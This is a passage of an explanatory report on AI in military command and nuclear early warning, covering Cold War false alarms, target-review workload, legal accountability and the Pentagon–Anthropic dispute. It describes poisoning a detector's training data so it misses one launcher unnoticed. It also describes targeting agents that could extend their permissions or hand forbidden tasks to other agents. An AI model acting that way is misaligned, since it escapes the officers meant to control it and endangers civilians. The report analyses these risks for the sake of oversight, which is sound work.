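| How often superiors change a subordinate's decision | More often | Less often |
| What units do when communications fail | Wait for orders | Continue with local data |
| Who can change weights and thresholds | Only headquarters or its contractor | Local commands, for their own area |
| How often commanders reject the top-ranked option when local facts contradict it | Rarely | Often |

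Researchers should compare each level's share of decisions as well as its total, because automation can increase the number of decisions at every level. If a headquarters goes from 10 decisions a day to 20 while its brigades go from 10 to 60, the headquarters makes twice as many decisions but its share falls from a half to a quarter. Fewer interventions from above may not mean that control has moved down, since subordinates may have learned to choose whatever their superiors want.

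An exercise could test the effect of default settings. The organisers would give every commander the same authority and access to the same data, but randomly assign half of them a different default ranking of targets. If the two groups chose different targets, the people who set the default would be influencing decisions that formally belonged to the commanders.

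## How can the centre be misled, and what follows for nuclear forces?

A headquarters can influence its own commanders' decisions through the software's settings. An enemy can also influence them by corrupting the information on commanders' screens, and an ordinary fault can have the same effect. In a conventional war, the result may be a wasted missile or a strike on a school. At a national centre, false information could also reach the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

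### How a false picture forms

| Cause | What the staff see | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys and false reports | A force that does not exist, or a real one in the wrong place | A different kind of sensor, or a source with no link to the first |
| Corrupted training data | Good results, except for certain objects | Tests on examples from someone other than the model's trainers |
| Compromised software | A program that seems to work normally | Separate records of what the program sent, received and changed |
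| Lost communications | A map that has stopped changing, or changes only by guesswork | The age of each report |
| A copied error | The same mistake on every screen | The original sensor reading |

Decoys fooled human analysts long before AI. But a decoy that fools one copy of a model will usually fool every other copy, whereas a second analyst may disagree with the first.

Corrupted training data can be hard to notice because engineers often judge a model by its average score. Suppose a detector labels 96% of 10,000 test images correctly, and 50 of the images show one type of missile launcher. If someone tampers with the training data so that the detector misses that launcher every time, its score falls by at most half a percentage point.

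When communications fail, software may keep moving a ship along its last known course, so the map looks normal for a while. The staff also have to work out why the reports stopped. A broken cable, jamming and the destruction of a base can all look the same from the capital.

People, like software, can mistake copies of one error for separate evidence, for example when a single wrong entry puts the same enemy brigade on three screens.

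### The AlpineQuest spyware

Spyware can spread through an app that shows no visible fault, as happened with AlpineQuest, a hikers' map app that Russian troops used to mark targets. *Android spyware trojan targets Russian military personnel who use Alpine Quest* (2025), from the Russian antivirus company Doctor Web, reports that attackers hid spyware in an older version of the app and offered it as a free copy of the more advanced edition. A fake channel on the messaging service Telegram sent users to a Russian app catalogue to download it, and later distributed the same file as an "update".

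The map still worked, so users had little reason to suspect the app. Each time someone opened it, it sent the attackers the phone's number, contacts and location, and information about the files on the phone. It sent the location again whenever the phone moved. The attackers could then add modules to steal particular files. They were most interested in confidential documents that users had sent through Telegram and WhatsApp, and in the app's own log of past locations.

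Positions from many infected phones could show where units gather and which roads they use, giving the attackers part of a common operational picture of the Russian side. One phone reveals little about an army, and Doctor Web did not publish a count of infected phones or identify the attackers, so the damage is unknown.

The spyware that Doctor Web described stole information but did not alter the map. Theft can still make deception easier, because an enemy who has read a headquarters' files knows what its staff believe and which false reports they would find plausible. A program with enough access to a command system could also change its records directly.

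The warning to users was also delayed. Doctor Web's *Android.Spy.1292.origin* dates the spyware's entry in the company's virus database to 4 February 2025, but the company published its report on 21 April, 11 weeks later. In the meantime, soldiers who did not use its antivirus software could have kept sending their positions to the attackers.

Russian developers have built a domestic alternative, ZOV Maps, which CSIS describes as the mapping backbone of the Glaz/Groza targeting software. If the armed forces control how soldiers download it, attackers will find it harder to pass off a fake copy. But drone operators and artillery crews would then depend on the same maps, and one bad update could mislead all of them at once.

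### Why a shared centre raises the stakes

Russia's National Defence Management Centre (NDMC), the Pentagon's National Military Command Center (NMCC) and China's Central Military Commission (CMC) each deal with both conventional and nuclear forces, so an error in work on one can affect work on the other. If an intelligence tool wrongly reports that an enemy is moving its missile launchers out of their bases, a duty officer may be more likely to believe an ambiguous satellite warning an hour later, because the two seem to support each other.

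Attacks on a centre that controls both conventional and nuclear forces are also hard to interpret. A country might jam the centre's links to disrupt air strikes, but the officers inside might fear that it is trying to cut them off from their nuclear forces before a larger attack. This misunderstanding is dangerous even if neither side intends a nuclear war.

### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

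On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the NMCC and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without President Jimmy Carter on board.

A missile from the Soviet Union would have needed about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine much less. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and decided after about six minutes that the alarm was false. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live system. The Air Force later built a separate site for such tests.

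On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, many more. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles approaching. The NMCC's screens showed submarine launches at a different time. Bomber crews started their engines.

Missiles from a submarine near the coast could have landed in roughly ten minutes. Staff phoned NORAD, whose sensors showed no sign of an attack, and the shifting numbers made little sense for a real one. The same fault returned three days later. Engineers traced it to a failed computer chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, in the communications equipment. The system constantly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with other digits. The system did not check these messages for such errors.

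The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the detection system itself. In a bunker south of Moscow, a new satellite warning system reported one American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether it was real. An American missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Soviet ground radars could detect it only late in its flight.

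Petrov reported a false alarm within a few minutes, before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. He thought that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He later said he had been about 50% sure he was right. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably triggered the alarm because it resembled missile exhaust. Much of the detail comes from Petrov's own interviews. He had no power to launch weapons himself, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

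### Which checks would survive with AI?

| What helped people find the error | How AI could strengthen the check | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor sites had detected nothing (1979 and 1980) | It compares every warning with the original readings in seconds | Staff see only a combined assessment and stop calling the sites |
| The numbers jumped about and screens disagreed (1980) | It flags changes that no real attack could produce | It smooths over the conflict, or gives every screen the same wrong answer |
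| Five missiles made no sense as a first strike (1983) | It suggests other explanations, such as sunlight on clouds | It writes a persuasive reason for a small attack |
| The officer distrusted a new system (1983) | It shows how often similar alerts were false | After years of good results, officers stop doubting it |

Part of the remedy doesn't require AI. An ordinary error check on the messages could have caught the 1980 fault, and keeping test data on separate computers would have prevented the 1979 alarm.

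The case for AI is strongest for errors like the one in 1983. Developers could train a model on years of satellite images of clouds, fires and rocket launches, and it might recognise the kind of reflection that Petrov's system reported as a missile. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information.

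But there has never been a large-scale nuclear attack, so a model would have to be trained on missile tests and simulations. The false alarm of 1979 came from a simulated attack. Such simulations are meant to look real, so asking whether the attack made sense, as Petrov later did, might not have exposed it. A model trained on similar simulations might have been even more confident that the attack was genuine.

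AI could also undo the benefit of using two independent kinds of sensor. In an invented example, each of two warning channels gives a false alarm on one check in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so together once in a million checks. Now suppose that both channels use the same AI software, which causes 5% of each channel's false alarms and always affects both together. Reliability engineers estimate the chance of a joint false alarm like this:

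**chance that both are wrong = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²**

Here p is the chance of a false alarm on one channel, and s is the share of false alarms with a common cause. The result is about one in 20,000, roughly 50 times the earlier figure. A command could avoid most of this increase by having officers read one channel directly, without the AI.

Supporters and critics also disagree about whether AI gives leaders more or less time to decide. Speakers at a forum in New York warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Faster analysis ought to have the opposite effect, because leaders could use the time saved on processing to think.

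Whether faster software makes a mistake more or less likely depends partly on physics. Software can assess a satellite warning in a second, but radar still cannot check that warning until a missile would have risen above its horizon. If officers take the assessment straight to the president and ask for a decision, a false alarm may arrive before radar can show that it is false. Using the saved minutes to wait for the radar makes a mistake less likely.

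Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks. No government has published tests showing which is greater for its own warning system.

### Warning, planning, communications and launch

AI in nuclear command can mean anything from a maintenance forecast to a machine that fires missiles. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, described several of these uses in an essay from about 2019, which is now best treated as a historical account. He wrote that elements of AI already supported management decisions about Russia's strategic nuclear forces. One modest project was a model for predicting when missile equipment would wear out, which had its full-scale test on air conditioners.

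Stefanovich expected AI in early warning to estimate an attack's size, source and possible purpose, and to predict the damage. A mistake would leave the leader's authority intact but give the leader false information. The same kind of failure occurred in all three Cold War alarms.

In planning, software could help move mobile missiles out of danger, identify targets in images and divide warheads among the targets. Staff can spend months reviewing a peacetime plan, but they would have only minutes to review one that software rewrote during an attack. The language models in simulated nuclear crises also sometimes changed their advice sharply under a deadline.

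AI could help find a working route for messages when an enemy damages or jams a communications network. In 2015, Russian researchers proposed an automated supply-management system for mobile missile units. They estimated that it would keep communications more stable under electronic attack and greatly reduce the data that units had to send. The two errors to fear in nuclear communications are losing a genuine order and accepting a false one, and making one less likely can make the other more likely.

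People worry most about AI making the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but there is no public evidence that any country has given it that decision. The nearest case is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system the Soviet Union built to get a retaliatory order through even if an attack killed its leaders. Stefanovich called automatic launches by Perimeter a theoretical possibility and wrote that a human always remains in the chain. He also thought that full automation was technically feasible and might be considered again if relations between the nuclear powers quickly became less stable.

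Stefanovich was more worried about officers who still make the decision but base it only on a machine's conclusions. A rule that a human must decide would not prevent this.

### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The pledge covers only the last of the four uses, so an early-warning model could still mislead both presidents even if both countries kept the pledge.

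American law goes a little further. In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 financial year, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, such as checking orders from command authorities and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This is a statement of policy and sets no technical test for a warning system.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes both the US-Chinese pledge and a more broadly worded policy from France and Britain, which is to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" seems to include early warning, but the phrase leaves each government to decide which actions are critical.

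The General Assembly adopted that resolution on 1 December 2025. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that rule out letting machines initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The dangers it lists include malfunctions, intrusion, hallucinations, automation bias and less time to respond. Like most Assembly resolutions, it does not bind governments.

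According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution, nine voted against and 44 abstained. The nine were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which was not among the nine, must have abstained.

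Three of the states that opposed the resolution had already promised human control in some form. The resolution asks for more than they had promised, since it covers whole command systems and invites states to report on their safeguards, so a vote against it does not show that a state wants machines to launch missiles. The clearest American explanation concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's fear of "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

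Russia voted against both resolutions. The nuclear resolution cites pledges by the United States, China, France and Britain, but none by Russia. Some Russian specialists are nevertheless cautious. Major General V. M. Burenok, who heads Russia's academy of rocket and artillery sciences, warned in the General Staff's journal that letting any system plan and act independently was "a very risky path", according to Fink (2021), in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*. His article covered military AI in general and was not a government commitment.

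### The debate in 2026

UN members held their first UN-organised exchange on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The informal exchange grew out of the general resolution, not the nuclear one. In April, the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) had argued that rivalry and uneven commitments limited what the nuclear resolution could achieve.

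Much of the year's expert advice was about how to put the promises into practice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that countries are adding AI to nuclear systems without the safeguards needed to manage the consequences. It calls for every nuclear-armed country to review how its systems could fail. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the political principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. One could be a rule that warning officers must always be able to contact a sensor site without going through the AI, as their predecessors did in 1979.

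On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 countries that have ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the meeting had still influenced them, but her examples, a British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a French compensation law, do not concern AI.

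## Who can check decisions made with AI, and who answers for them?

Governments that promise human control over nuclear weapons or conventional air strikes rarely specify what the human must do. American commanders say that people make the final decision on every target the Maven Smart System (MSS) suggests, but approving a target can take an hour of checking or a single click.

### Fourteen minutes per target

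In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, and a headquarters keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock. They have 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes of one person's attention for each target. This assumes that nobody takes a break and that proposals arrive evenly. If half the proposals arrive in the first four hours, the reviewers have 4.8 minutes for each of those. If two people must also check each one independently, each person has 2.4 minutes.

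How the staff divide their time matters as much as the average time per target. If 800 of the targets are fixed sites from an old list and take five minutes each to recheck, the staff can spend 52 minutes on each of the other 200. But the school in Minab was on an old list, so even a five-minute check has to include a recent image.

One of the Israeli officers who described the Lavender program to Yuval Abraham recalled far shorter reviews, of about 20 seconds per name. The Israeli military disputes the officers' account.

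The table lists what a reviewer needs to verify, and what the headquarters has to save so that someone can reconstruct the decision later.

| What to verify | What to save |
|---|---|
| What is at the location now | The latest image, its date and the name of whoever checked the label |
| Whether the sources are recent and independent | The original reports, with their dates and any alerts about their age |
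| Why the target is military | The stated reason and any legal advice |
| Which civilians are nearby | The expected harm and how the staff estimated it |
| Whether another weapon or time would be safer | The options considered and the reason for the choice |
| How the software reached its suggestion | The software version, settings, inputs, output and anything the screen hid |
| Who has authority to approve the strike | The person's name, the time spent and any changes made |

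The headquarters has to keep the language model's original answer as well as the question the user typed, because the model may answer the same question differently the next day.

These records would also help an inspector judge whether reviewers had properly checked the targets. If reviewers rejected two targets out of 1,000 and typically spent 30 seconds on each, either the list was very accurate or they were approving targets without properly checking them. To help tell which, the inspector could recheck a random sample of 50 approved targets. If 5% of the approvals were wrong, the sample would have about a 92% chance of including at least one wrong approval.

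Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's language model for national security users, recorded a risk score for each prompt, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts, so only the government and its contractors could have used them to check how staff worked with the model.

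### What the law requires before an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty from 1977. Russia and China have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the treaty's rules on attacks as customary law. People who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, as far as feasible;
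- refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they expect;
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive;
- warn civilians in advance if the attack may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it.

If there is doubt about whether a school or a house is in military use, attackers must presume that it is not.

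No rule sets a minimum time for a review. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so better software could raise the standard. Staff who can call up last week's satellite image in seconds would struggle to justify relying on one from seven years ago. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but someone still has to judge whether the military advantage justifies the expected deaths.

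### Who answers for a mistake

Software cannot stand trial. The commander who orders a strike remains responsible for that decision, and the officers who verified the target answer for their own part. Investigators should judge them on the information reasonably available at the time.

Relying on software is not an offence in itself. A commander who trusted a well-tested program and saw no sign of a fault has a good defence, but ignoring a warning that the intelligence was out of date would make it much weaker. A commander who knows that tired staff are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's advice, can also be expected to plan for it.

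Prosecutors usually have to prove more than a mistake. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. Commanders can also be guilty if they failed to act when they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes. This rule does not fit a faulty program well, because a program is not a subordinate and does not commit crimes.

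Mistaken military attacks usually end without criminal charges, as in this case, which did not involve AI. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military blamed human errors and equipment failures and disciplined 16 people. It brought no criminal charges because it concluded that the crew did not know they were firing at a hospital.

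AI could make guilt harder to establish by spreading errors among more people. An engineer might set a threshold too low, an analyst might leave an old record in a database, and a reviewer might miss both mistakes. None of them would necessarily have committed a crime. The state would still be responsible for any violation by its forces and could owe compensation. Suing the supplier would be difficult in the United States, where courts often protect contractors that built military equipment to government specifications.

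### American rules on weapons and testing

The main published American rule on autonomy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean approving each shot. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions and retest it after significant software changes. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

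MSS may fall outside these rules because it proposes targets and leaves the selection to a person. If so, the directive regulates a drone that selects its own targets more strictly than a program that proposes targets to someone with little time to review them.

Such software must still meet other requirements. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, its staff and cloud providers test the model's security and compare its answers with those of people and earlier versions. These tests don't measure whether a tired reviewer will notice the model's mistakes.

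Recent changes have favoured speed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees realistic weapons testing to 46 people, about half its previous size. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, he set a goal of giving the forces new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and ordered officials to add a clause allowing "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services. Newer models may be better, but a 30-day target leaves little time to test them with a headquarters' own documents and tools.

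### Outside checks in three countries

| Check | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Controls funding, holds hearings and can demand explanations | Passes a defence budget that is largely secret and rarely challenges the military | Approves the defence budget but does not command or investigate the forces independently |
| Auditors and inspectors | Publish many of their findings | Mostly report within the state | Answer to Xi through the Central Military Commission (CMC) |
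| Courts | Can review contracts but rarely judge a choice of target | Try soldiers but do not act as an independent check on leaders | Work under Party leadership |
| Press | Publishes leaks and criticism | Faces long prison sentences for "false information" about the forces | Needs official permission to publish on military matters |

The United States has by far the strongest outside checks, but they often work slowly or only after something has gone wrong. After the Minab strike, for example, the public learned more from journalists and a senator than from the Pentagon.

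Officials can also refuse to answer. When DefenseScoop asked how the Pentagon would transfer MSS to a new office, an official declined to comment, citing operational security. A former senior defence official found this unconvincing, since the Pentagon was publishing videos of its strikes every day. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University said that MSS raised "some really gnarly questions" and that Congress would want more oversight. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called for closer scrutiny of the personal ties between technology executives and the Trump administration.

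American courts are reluctant to judge the choice of military targets. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide whether President Bill Clinton had been wrong to order a missile strike on a Sudanese medicine factory, because it considered this a political question. Courts are more willing to examine how the Pentagon treats a company.

International courts can pursue some officials whom domestic courts do not. In June 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Valery Gerasimov, whose General Staff runs Russia's National Defence Management Centre (NDMC), over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. Russia does not recognise the court and has not handed him over. Inside Russia, commanders can use the ministry's database of drone footage to check operators, but outsiders cannot use it to check the commanders.

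Zhang Shengmin, one of the two remaining members of China's Central Military Commission, comes from the body that polices the armed forces. Lim argues that two members are too few for the commission to function as a Party committee. PLA Daily has published about 340 articles that connect AI with training data or data quality, so Chinese officers can discuss technical faults in public. They cannot publicly discuss how Xi's purges affect honest reporting.

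Allies have a different kind of influence, because they can withhold intelligence, bases or airspace. An ally could also demand records of how American software used its intelligence, but the Pentagon would agree only if the intelligence were valuable enough.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Suppliers can try to limit how a government uses their AI, as Anthropic did. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use the models to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks without human involvement.

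In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

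The Pentagon became more suspicious of Anthropic after an operation on 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about how the military used its technology in the raid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote that a question from an Anthropic executive had raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of its technology.

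Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to label the company a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

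The next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to give contractors that order. The war with Iran began a day after the announcement, while MSS still used Claude.

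On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

| Question | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
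|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | A procurement law dating from 2010 | A broader supply chain security law from 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a risk under that law? | No, because the law covers an adversary's sabotage or subversion | Yes, because a supplier could manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive |
| Did the government punish the company for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
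| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, because urgency allowed the hearing to come afterwards |
| Result | The court cancelled the designation | The court upheld the designation by two votes to one |

The two courts also viewed the technology differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. If so, the company could not switch off a deployed model in the middle of a war.

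The appeals judges focused on later models, because Anthropic trains each new version and the Pentagon could not keep using old ones forever. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is a real concern, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. The difference was that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic.

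Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deliberate, deceptive interference, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The California case also showed how weakly Congress checked the decision. Before using the older law, Secretary Hegseth had to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters without that explanation, and Congress did not ask for more. Without the lawsuit, the public might never have seen the letters or Michael's four-page memo justifying the label.

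### Where the case stands

The two rulings leave the designation under the 2018 law in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request.

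The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

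The administration has been divided over the Anthropic blacklist. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed it despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Earlier, in spring, other parts of the government had been discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it.

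The Pentagon also turned to other suppliers. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American. Google and SpaceX later reached agreements, according to CSIS. Michael said connecting a model to classified systems took a lot of work and that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model. Having several models would make a supplier's refusal less disruptive, but each one would need its own tests.

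### Should a supplier set limits on a government?

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace a company's chief executive. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the software will be available. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If several suppliers imposed different conditions, a military staff might need to check licence terms before using its own planning tools.

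Anthropic replied that it was not trying to make military decisions. It said it understood its models' weaknesses and did not want to sell the models for jobs they could not do safely. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, at the appeal hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply stop buying from a company it did not trust. The government's lawyer said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

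Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. It is less clear whether it may also exclude a company from other contractors' military work because the company refused its terms. If it can, suppliers have a strong reason not to disclose doubts about a product.

Contract limits are a weak safeguard. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use, so it would have had to learn of a breach from someone else. Its two limits also did not cover most headquarters work, including target lists that a person approves. But a contract term allowing "any lawful use" is only as restrictive as the law and the government's interpretation of it. If that interpretation is secret, Congress and the courts may have no chance to challenge it.

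### Agents that propose targets within seconds

*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) describes plans for software agents that would offer commanders new targets, and concerns about the agents' power and governance. Hegseth's January strategy had already included a project to develop agents for work ranging from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. These plans do not show that commanders use such agents in combat.

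The speed would make the review problem much worse. An agent that proposed one target every ten seconds would produce 8,640 a day. The ten reviewers in the earlier example would have 100 seconds for each, and the headquarters would need about 86 reviewers on duty at all times to give each target the original 14.4 minutes. It could instead limit proposals to the number its staff can check, but it would then lose much of the speed.

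An agent can also take actions before it answers a commander's question. It might search for a vehicle, redirect a drone to look at it, estimate civilian harm and rank the available weapons. A reviewer who sees only the final list may not know that the agent failed to find a recent image and used an old one. The California court noted that a language model's mistakes are riskier when it acts with little or no supervision.

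Before such an agent is used, someone has to decide which databases it may search, whether it may move sensors and who can change its instructions. A named officer should be responsible for those permissions, and the agent should not be able to extend them or approve its own proposals. The agent's log should include failed searches, and the headquarters needs a way to stop the agent without losing the rest of its map. Many small agents could still get around these limits if one can pass another agent a task that the first is not allowed to do, so the permissions have to cover the whole group.
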